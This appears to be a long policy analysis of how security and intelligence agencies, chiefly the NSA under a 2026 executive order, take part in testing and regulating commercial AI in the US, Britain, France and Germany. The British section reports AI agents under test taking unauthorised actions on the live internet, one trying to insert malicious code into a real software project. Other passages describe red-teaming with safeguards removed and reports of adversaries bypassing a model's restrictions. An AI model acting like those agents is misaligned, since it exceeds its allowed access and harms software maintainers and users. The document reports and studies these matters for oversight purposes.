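# Intelligence and Security Services Inside Domestic AI Regulators

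## What does a security agency do inside an AI regulator, and why invite one?

Governments have begun to give intelligence and security agencies a role in overseeing commercial artificial intelligence. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in Britain a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became interim director of the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the state body that tests advanced models. For decades before this, such agencies held seats or vetoes where officials set encryption standards, licensed telecom networks and wrote cybersecurity rules.

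Different kinds of security agency can offer a regulator different things. Signals intelligence agencies, such as the NSA and GCHQ, collect communications, breaking codes and hacking computers to get them. Their mathematicians and hackers have the skills most relevant to judging what an AI model could do to a network. Domestic security services, such as Britain's MI5, look for spies and terrorists at home. They may know that a foreign service is trying to recruit an engineer at an AI company, but they can offer much less advice on testing the engineer's model. Cyber agencies defend networks by issuing warnings, helping victims after a break-in and telling government departments how to secure their machines. National security secretariats, such as France's SGDSN, work for a prime minister or president, coordinate the other agencies' work and collect little intelligence themselves.

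Countries differ over where a cyber agency belongs. Britain put its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) inside GCHQ, an intelligence service, and France's equivalent sits under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN). The United States placed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security, outside the intelligence services. Germany's cyber agency grew out of the cipher office of the foreign intelligence service and has answered to the interior ministry since 1991. The British arrangement lets defenders work beside people who watch foreign hackers. It also weakens trust, because a company that reports a flaw cannot be sure who else in the intelligence service will read the report.

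Some of the bodies that these agencies join are full regulators, which can give orders, and others are testing institutes, which can only measure and report. The US Federal Communications Commission, a full regulator, banned the sale of foreign-made routers in March 2026 (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*). The American testing institute is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. (It began as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026.) Transformer credits it with some of the best technical talent in Washington, but it has only about $15 million this year, and nobody in government or the companies is legally required to listen to it. UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, but it has no direct regulatory powers either.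 Joining one of these institutes therefore gives a security agency a role in testing, but any power over companies has to come from somewhere else, such as an executive order or a minister who follows its advice.

### Five roles, from adviser to parent

In rising order of power, a security agency can be:

1. An adviser, which shares what it knows and leaves the decision to others. The NSA set up an AI Security Center to study threats to AI and help defence contractors secure their systems, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*.
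2. A tester, which examines models itself. By May 2026 the NSA was testing Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had held back from full release because of its hacking ability, as Defense One reported in *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).
3. The setter of a threshold, which decides where the line falls and which models cross it. The NSA's director does this under Executive Order 14409.
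4. The holder of a veto, which can block a release. The closest American case belongs to a civilian department: on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic the letter behind what War on the Rocks calls an unprecedented shutdown of its models.
5. The parent body, to which the testing institute itself belongs. In May 2026 the national cyber director proposed a centre for evaluating models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies. The June order created no such centre.

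Some agencies also hold a formal seat, meaning a right in law or written agreement to be consulted or to vote. That right may matter less than how often the regulator follows the agency's advice. If the regulator always defers to the agency, the agency in effect has a veto. An agency that tests models has very little influence if nobody acts on its results. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department acted in June, but according to Transformer the results hardly affected the decision, which came out of a contest among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders to influence the president.

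That contest has since brought the testing centre closer to the White House. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, described a request that officials at the centre report informally to a White House office. President Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar in October. Clayton now coordinates federal AI policy, but no intelligence agency has taken over the centre.

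### Secrecy and the dual mission

Security agencies bring their own secrecy rules. A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would harm national security, and American rules set the level by the expected harm, from "confidential" (damage) to "secret" (serious damage) to "top secret" (exceptionally grave damage). To read classified material, a person must have a clearance, which follows a background check, and must need the material for their work. They often have to read it in a guarded room. Classified benchmarking applies these rules to AI testing, so that the methods, the pass mark or the results stay secret, possibly even from the company whose model is being tested.

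There are sound reasons to keep the tests secret. A list of the tasks that best reveal a model's skill at sabotage would be useful to saboteurs, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But secrecy also prevents companies from challenging the tests. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the American threshold rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

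Freedom-of-information laws, which let anyone ask a public body for its records, allow the same secrecy. In the United States, one exemption covers properly classified records in any agency's files, and a 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold even unclassified details of its organisation and activities. British law goes further by excluding GCHQ from the Freedom of Information Act altogether. Other public bodies may also refuse to release information that came from GCHQ or relates to it, without weighing the public interest in disclosure. Once a civilian institute files a threat assessment from GCHQ, that part of its records is therefore about as closed as GCHQ's own.

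The dual mission is harder to manage because it concerns the agency's motives. The NSA both protects systems and breaks into them, so it may benefit from the same flaw that a company hopes it will help fix. Governments use "equities processes" to decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. With AI, the agency might also want to use the model it is examining. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) relates that officials told the *New York Times* the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. At a conference that August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models".

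The rules also blur the line between testing a model and acquiring it. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on AI models, which the law firm Hunton summarised in *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*. Under that guidance, an intelligence agency has "acquired" a model when it hosts or accesses the model in a way not open to the general public. An unreleased model that the NSA is testing would seem to qualify. The NSA is therefore a prospective user of the hacking skills it assesses, though none of this proves that it has skewed a judgement about a model to suit its hackers.

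### The case for involvement

One argument for inviting a security agency is its technical expertise. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a panel in May 2026 that the NSA was "where our real computational brains are" and that it would be insane to keep the most capable hacking tools from it (reported by Defense One). Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials calls the NSA's expertise critical to dealing with the weaknesses of leading models. Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, thinks the intelligence agencies should "obviously" take part.

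The case for inviting a security agency rests largely on knowledge that civilians lack. An agency that reads a hostile service's messages may know what that service's hackers are attempting and where they are stuck, and so whether a given model would help them get further. Without that information, a civilian tester has to guess which abilities matter. The agencies also already have cleared staff and laboratories fit for secret work, which a new institute would need years to assemble. Some of their staff have broken into well-defended networks themselves, so they are better placed to judge whether a model could.

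Supporters also cite the risk of theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to build it and can remove its safeguards. Budd's letter warns of "exfiltration of technology by our adversaries". Security agencies have long experience of counter-intelligence, which is new to most software companies.

Himes, Budd and Uren are all well disposed to the agencies, but none of them would hand the job over entirely. Himes wanted the Commerce Department to have a role as well. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. Uren argues that the intelligence community should not be in charge of assessing models, because AI raises questions far beyond cybersecurity. Companies worry, for example, that their models might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which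 are outside the NSA's field.

### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

The United States already has an arrangement in which security agencies help and a civilian body is in charge. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. CAISI examines models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

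Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for attack code may learn only that it refuses, not whether it could write the code. Without the safeguards, the tester can see what the model is able to do, which is roughly what someone who stole the weights could get from it. Such a model is also riskier to keep on a server and more useful to a hacker, so developers have good reason to care who in government has access to it.

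The agreements let evaluators from across government take part and support testing in classified environments. Security agencies can therefore work on these models while the companies deal with a civilian centre under voluntary terms. The arrangement's weakness showed within days, when the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters could not get an explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Uren, drawing on the *Washington Post*, attributes the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House during a fight between Commerce officials and national security aides. There is no sign that the NSA asked for it.

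Specialists from the agencies advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. Members jointly develop test methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which they attack a model to find its weaknesses. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional arms.

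The taskforce's mix of members addresses Uren's worry about expertise better than the NSA alone could. It also shows that an intelligence agency will serve under a civilian chair. The quality of the taskforce's work is harder to judge, because NIST's account lists its members and aims but no findings.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

A better-documented case concerns nuclear weapons. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American stockpile, began assessing Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic would have struggled to do this alone because, under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon design information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A private firm therefore can't compile the right answers and check its model against them.

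In August 2025, Anthropic and the US Department of Energy announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts content, to tell worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) illustrates the task with a scientist who asks Claude about reactors and a spy who probes it for weapons secrets.

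According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs, at a security classification that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier. Because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, which it generated using examples from the NNSA as models. The NNSA compared the scores with the correct labels, Anthropic refined the system, and they repeated the process.

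In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right. These are good results, but they are limited evidence of how it would perform in ordinary use. If every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, the two percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas in real traffic even harmless talk of nuclear matters is rare. If the test had 400 prompts, for example, only about 100 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 100 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate the classifier would wrongly flag a fair number of students and newspaper readers.

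When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The division of labour matters more to the question of power than the percentages do. The NNSA supplied knowledge, attacked the model and checked the answers, none of which required authority over Claude's release. But the NNSA is a more favourable example than an intelligence service would be, because it is a weapons agency with nothing to gain from a chatbot that gives away bomb designs. The NSA might well want the best hacking model for itself.

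### What needs power and what needs only advice

The people who run the tests need knowledge of threats from the people who hold it, and in the nuclear case a carefully written list was enough to pass it on. But the agency has to be willing to share. The NNSA chose to write its list so that Anthropic could read it, and another agency might prefer to keep its secrets. A legal duty to share would address that reluctance more directly than a power over releases would. In some fields the knowledge can be public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published a benchmark for chemical risks in October 2026 through a partnership with the Commerce Department's centre.

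Some organisations outside the intelligence agencies also have secure laboratories and cleared staff. Mingyan Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), lists several federally funded research centres that already have both and hold defence contracts, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Energy Department's laboratories are members of TRAINS.

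Security agencies' skill in hacking is a reason to use them as testers, and the NSA would need early access to powerful models for its own defensive work even if it had no say over their release. That access can run through a civilian body. The NSA's British counterparts have said that they get access to Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Access in the United States was less orderly. In April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's institute had access to Mythos, but CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not, as Axios reported in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

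Other bodies can also develop the skill, and security agencies can lose it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, though UK AISI works with the NCSC and has had its help. The Brennan Center points out that the US administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA escaped deep cuts but lost leaders in what the centre calls a politically motivated purge.

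Protecting weights from theft is the part of the case with the least public evidence. For this, a company needs help with its defences and warnings about who is trying to get in. The NSA already gives cybersecurity companies this kind of help through a collaboration centre, and The Washington Times (2024) expected its work with AI companies to follow the same pattern. Giving an agency the right to decide which models count as dangerous does nothing to protect weights, and each government copy of an unreleased model is another copy that could be stolen.

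Some public body does need authority, however, because a voluntary agreement does not bind a developer who declines to sign, and good test results are no use if ministers ignore them, as CAISI's experience in June suggests. But a civilian official with a clearance could hold that authority. The argument for giving it to a security agency is narrower. A threshold for hacking ability may reveal which attacks the country's networks could not withstand, so whoever sets it has to know those weaknesses and keep them secret. Liu accepts enough of this to leave the final decision with cleared federal agencies, but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. The need to know and protect network weaknesses does not justify letting the NSA set thresholds for chemistry or biology.

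## What does the National Security Agency decide about civilian AI in the United States?

The NSA's authority over commercial models comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. About half of the order is about defending American computers. For example, it has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse where AI companies, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure can share the software flaws they find and agree which to patch first. Section 3, a few paragraphs long, deals with commercial models.

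Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process to measure how well a model can hack. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The last step is a determination that "shall be made by the Director of NSA", who must first consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

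That second list omits the Treasury, Commerce and NIST. In May, PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* had described CAISI, NIST's testing centre, as the government's primary point of contact for the AI industry. A month later, NIST had a formal role in designing the tests but no stated role in deciding which models cross the threshold.

It is unclear what the director determines. Grammatically, "such a determination" seems to refer to the threshold, the level of hacking skill at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the NSA a gatekeeper, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* takes the agency to be designating individual models as well. Senator Budd's office read the passage as letting the agencies set the threshold together and the director decide when to share assessments with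 developers. If the director only sets the threshold, a civilian body such as CAISI could decide which models meet it. Most accounts assume that the director does both, but the framework that would settle the point is secret.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer is finishing a model called Heron and suspects it is good at hacking. The developer asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. The order allows this question but does not specify which office should answer it, how long the answer may take, or whether the developer must hand Heron over for testing or can submit its own test results. The developer can't work out the answer alone, because the threshold is classified.

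Staying silent may not help either, because once Heron is on sale, the NSA can get access like any other customer and test it. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute as saying, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, so its practical effect depends on how officials with other powers, and nervous customers, respond to it.

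On day 20, the developer learns that Heron is covered. It may not learn the score, since the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order has no procedure for a retest or an appeal. Under Section 5(c), the order also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government. Nearly every executive order contains such a clause. Heron's developer could still sue under other laws, but it would have to contest a test it had never seen. Anthropic sued under other laws after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

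On day 21 the developer gives the government access to Heron. It may give access for up to 30 days before it plans to release Heron to "other trusted partners", so it could offer just a week. The order does not define access. According to Defense One, the word could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government system or testing it against classified networks. A version on a government machine is harder to take back than an account on the company's service. The order provides for "appropriate" confidentiality, security and limits on use, but the developer has to negotiate the terms.

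On day 35 a government tester gets Heron to break into software that hospitals use. Section 3 does not require the tester to tell Heron's developer or the software's maker, although the Treasury's clearinghouse could pass the flaw on. The developer might also think the result is exaggerated, or prefer a different remedy. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) foresees both kinds of dispute, and the order names nobody to settle them.

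The 30 days run out at the end of day 50. If the tests are unfinished or the two sides still disagree, the order has no rule for what happens next. Formally, the developer can go ahead. Just Security points out that it is unclear whether the government then keeps its access.

On day 51 Heron goes to its trusted partners, whom the developer and the government have chosen together. The order does not define a trusted partner or provide a way to break a deadlock over the choice. Since the stated purposes include protecting critical infrastructure, banks and power companies are obvious candidates. A place on the list would also be worth money, because early access to the best model gives a firm an advantage over rivals without it. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to put themselves in a good position.

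Heron's ordinary customers get the model last, and the order sets no date for their access. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, though news reports often described it as a review before publication. The partners could then have Heron for a week or a year before the public does. Just Security raises the possibility that a developer and the government might never release a model to the public. The order doesn't cover updates either, so if the developer improves Heron's coding skills in the following month, nobody outside government can tell whether the process starts again.

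### Why the window shrank from 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the ceremony. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI czar until March, reportedly led the opposition. He later called the shorter window a "game changer" because labs could comply without delaying releases.

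BGR found one other notable change from the draft. The signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to be consulted. Neither change reduced the NSA's role. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that White House officials had been planning that role in May, while the spy agencies and Commerce disagreed over who should test models. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won on timing but lost overall, because Trump signed "practically the same document".

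The president and his advisers therefore chose the NSA and set the length of the window. The NSA may have lobbied for the job, but when Nextgov/FCW asked about it, the agency's spokesperson referred the question to the White House.

### The export-control order of 12 June

The administration took its most forceful step ten days after the signing, without relying on the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, directed Anthropic to suspend any foreign national's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

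The bureau had apparently heard from another company that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. It can't have relied on the new classified tests, which the Brennan Center notes could not have been rolled out by then. The order gave Commerce only a consultative role, but the department's existing export-control powers were enough to take two products off the market.

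There is little sign that the NSA had a role in this episode beyond being affected by it. Defense One reported that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, and an agency that had planned the ban would probably have protected its own access first. This is not proof, since one part of the NSA could have given advice without another part knowing. But the public evidence points to Commerce and to the people competing for influence over the president.

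Officials' motives for the June decision are disputed. In February, the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports suspicions that this feud influenced the decision, but the administration's allies deny that it did. Officials could have had a real security concern and still acted on it sooner because of the feud.

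### GPT-5.6 and the finished framework

On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and had told it who the partners were. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company objected to this kind of access becoming the "long-term default".

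The release roughly resembled the process in section 3, with the government seeing the model early and a group of trusted partners getting it next. But that framework did not exist yet, and OpenAI did not name the officials who made the request. On 8 July Axios reported that "the Trump administration" had cleared the company for a broad launch. The NSA may have helped test the model, but no public evidence shows that it asked for the delay or ended it.

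In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases at the time. By the end of June, officials had forced one company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to hold back its own.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that a White House official said the administration had finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials told developers that the framework would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In late August, Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director,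 spoke of many conversations with developers but did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model. The director may by now have decided that several models are covered, or that none are.

The agency may also be using its influence outside the framework. In December, press reports suggested that the NSA had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. The agency did not say whether it had (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). If the reports are right, the request is the NSA's most direct known attempt to restrain civilian AI companies. Section 3 would not have authorised the request, because that section covers the testing and release of models, not what companies study.

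### Is this a licensing system?

An ordinary licensing system forbids an activity until an official permits it. Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Several critics think the administration has built a licensing system anyway.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, set out the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the steps together amount to one. The government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who may use it early and has begun to decide when the public gets it. A company that has watched Anthropic lose its two best products will think hard before refusing a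 request. Conner also fears that an administration could secretly let one political party have a powerful model before an election and keep it from the other.

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing, because officials had intervened arbitrarily and after the event. After 12 June, the journalist Timothy B. Lee saw it as an open question whether Anthropic was a special case. His *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) treated GPT-5.6 as showing that it was not.

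These critics are not all independent. Conner also wrote the article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that is often cited alongside the think tank's paper as a second authority. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds some useful questions, such as who has access to the framework and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a lot to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on companies' willingness to let it test their models.

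The administration calls the framework voluntary and, under the order, it is. The order relies on no statute, and *Just Security* argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme with so little legal support. The action against Anthropic can't have been a punishment for refusing the framework, because the framework did not exist at the time. Both interventions were also short. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and approval of GPT-5.6 took 12 days.

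The critics have the stronger argument about how companies will behave. Commerce has shown that it can remove a model within days without needing the NSA's label, and any developer deciding whether to "volunteer" now has to take that into account. But the two cases date from June and early July, before the framework was complete, so they are better evidence of the pressure behind the framework than of how officials have applied it since.

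If this is a licensing system, the NSA has not so far issued the licences. The White House and Commerce have made the decisions that affected companies. The NSA could still become much more powerful without any change to the order if Commerce began to treat "covered frontier model" as grounds for an export ban. Whether a company could sell its product would then depend on a secret score. There is no public sign that Commerce has done this, but the order does not prevent it.

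Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), by contrast, thinks in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order provides the framework for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Even Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress, where several bills are pending, to attach conditions such as disclosure and court review. *Just Security* suggests that large developers may prefer not to have such rules, because they have the access and influence to benefit from case-by-case deals.

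### What CISA's losses do to the balance

On paper, CISA is a civilian counterweight to the NSA. It helps build the tests, and the NSA's director must consult CISA's director before making a determination. CISA defends civilian networks and does not spy, so it has more reason than the NSA to ask what a model could do to a water company or a rural hospital.

But CISA is weak. It has lost a third of its staff, and according to the Brennan Center it had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The White House's latest budget proposal would cut its funding by another $700 million. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio to lead the agency. LoSapio is the security chief of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence and intelligence contracts.

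The order also gave CISA, the smaller agency, 30 days to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems, expand programmes for AI-based defensive tools, and help states, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity services. The same people may have to do this work and the benchmarking. CISA still did not have Mythos in April, when the NSA already did, and an agency that has not used a model can hardly challenge another agency's judgement of it.

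The right to be consulted therefore gives CISA less influence than it appears to. If CISA can't run its own tests, it has to take the NSA's results largely on trust, and the NSA's director gains influence that the order did not grant. The Treasury is unlikely to fill the gap, because it knows the threats to banks well but, in the Brennan Center's view, lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks across government. No one has shown that the NSA caused CISA's weakness. The White House made the cuts, and it also removed some of the NSA's own leaders. A confirmed CISA director with enough staff could restore some of the agency's influence without any change to the order.

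### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees the other three layers.

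None of these layers gives the NSA or any other security agency a role. The monitoring partly overlaps with the NSA's tests because it includes cybersecurity risks and models that hack into systems unintentionally. It also covers biological and chemical threats, which the June order leaves out of its benchmarks. The companies do the work themselves and pay for the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

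The later deadlines did not change this division of labour. On 3 December the White House said the six companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord's closest connection to the intelligence services is Clayton, who is both AI czar and Director of National Intelligence. He has a say in how the accord develops, but his two posts do not give the NSA a role in it.

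The accord and the order could also produce conflicting findings about the same model. An auditor without a security clearance can't see the NSA's threshold, so a company might pass its audit in January and learn in February that its model is a covered frontier model. Neither document has a rule for what the company should do then.

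## Where else do security bodies help govern civilian AI?

Security bodies in Britain, France and Germany help test AI models but have no power to stop a release. Italy has gone further and made its national cybersecurity agency an enforcer of the EU's AI Act. In China, the police ministry co-issued the rules for chatbots, and the main civilian intelligence service belongs to a panel that can keep products out of sensitive networks. No official in any of these five countries is known to set a secret threshold for commercial models, as the NSA's director does.

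### Britain

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Its director is a civil servant who answers to the technology secretary through the department. The institute works with the NCSC on cybersecurity, but no statute gives the NCSC a vote there or a right to be consulted. On the five-role scale, the NCSC is an adviser that sometimes helps with tests.

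Nobody in this arrangement can give a company orders. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that UK AISI can discover a dangerous ability but can't make the developer strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit to more tests. It also depends on companies to hand over their models, and a company it criticises too harshly may withhold the next one. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, credit UK AISI with advantages including £66 million a year, priority access to computing power and better salaries than the rest of the civil service can pay.

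Only one of the institute's leaders, the interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, although some reports say this of the leadership as a whole. The previous director, Oliver Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office, while the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had both worked at AI companies. Beaumont presumably has contacts at GCHQ and may share its view of which dangers matter most. But his appointment gave GCHQ no authority over the institute, and ministers decided to narrow UK AISI's remit towards security in February 2025, before he arrived.

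Oversight is split between committees. The House of Commons science committee can question the institute, while the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), whose members see classified material, oversees GCHQ, including the NCSC. The ISC has complained for years that governments have moved security work into ordinary departments without extending its remit.

An incident in July 2026 showed why outside scrutiny might be useful. AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Wählisch praises UK AISI for finding and disclosing the problem on its own, but wants the new German institute to have an independent process for reviewing serious incidents.

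### France

In France, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise jointly run the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which the government inaugurated on 31 January 2025. The national testing laboratory, LNE (2025), lists four members: itself, the cyber agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government team that gives digital regulators technical help.

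The SGDSN is therefore a parent body, the top rank on the scale, but its institute, INESIA, has no power over companies. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, and its members work together as separate organisations. Its three missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, secure advanced models and support regulation. The SGDSN can influence which models INESIA studies and which risks it looks for, which may matter a good deal to researchers but doesn't keep a product off the market.

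The SGDSN's influence is probably larger than a half share, because it jointly leads the institute and also oversees ANSSI, one of the institute's four members. The enterprise directorate's job is to help French industry grow, so as a counterweight it has good reason to resist secrecy or delay that would hurt French AI companies, but less reason to speak up for someone whom a police algorithm has wrongly flagged.

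The president appoints the head of the SGDSN, who answers to the prime minister. No statute created INESIA, so none requires it to report to parliament. But France avoids much of the dual mission problem because its foreign intelligence service and armed forces do the hacking, while ANSSI does only defensive work.

The French government has planned a separate system for enforcing the EU's AI Act. Under the plan, published in September 2025, the consumer protection and competition directorate would coordinate several civilian regulators, including the data protection authority. ANSSI would act as an adviser, providing these regulators with technical expertise alongside PEReN.

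### Germany

Germany's National Security Council, which is made up of ministers, decided on 8 June 2026 to create the AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). According to Wählisch, the issue had gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system.

The council is a cabinet committee chaired by the chancellor. Under its rules of procedure, set out in the Bundesregierung's *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2025), its members are the chancellor, eight other ministers and the head of the chancellery. The heads of the federal intelligence services attend but are not members, and the chancellor can send them out and continue with ministers alone. The chancellor can also make a session secret and classify its decisions up to the highest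 level. Ministers made the decision on an AI institute, though the intelligence chiefs may well have argued for one.

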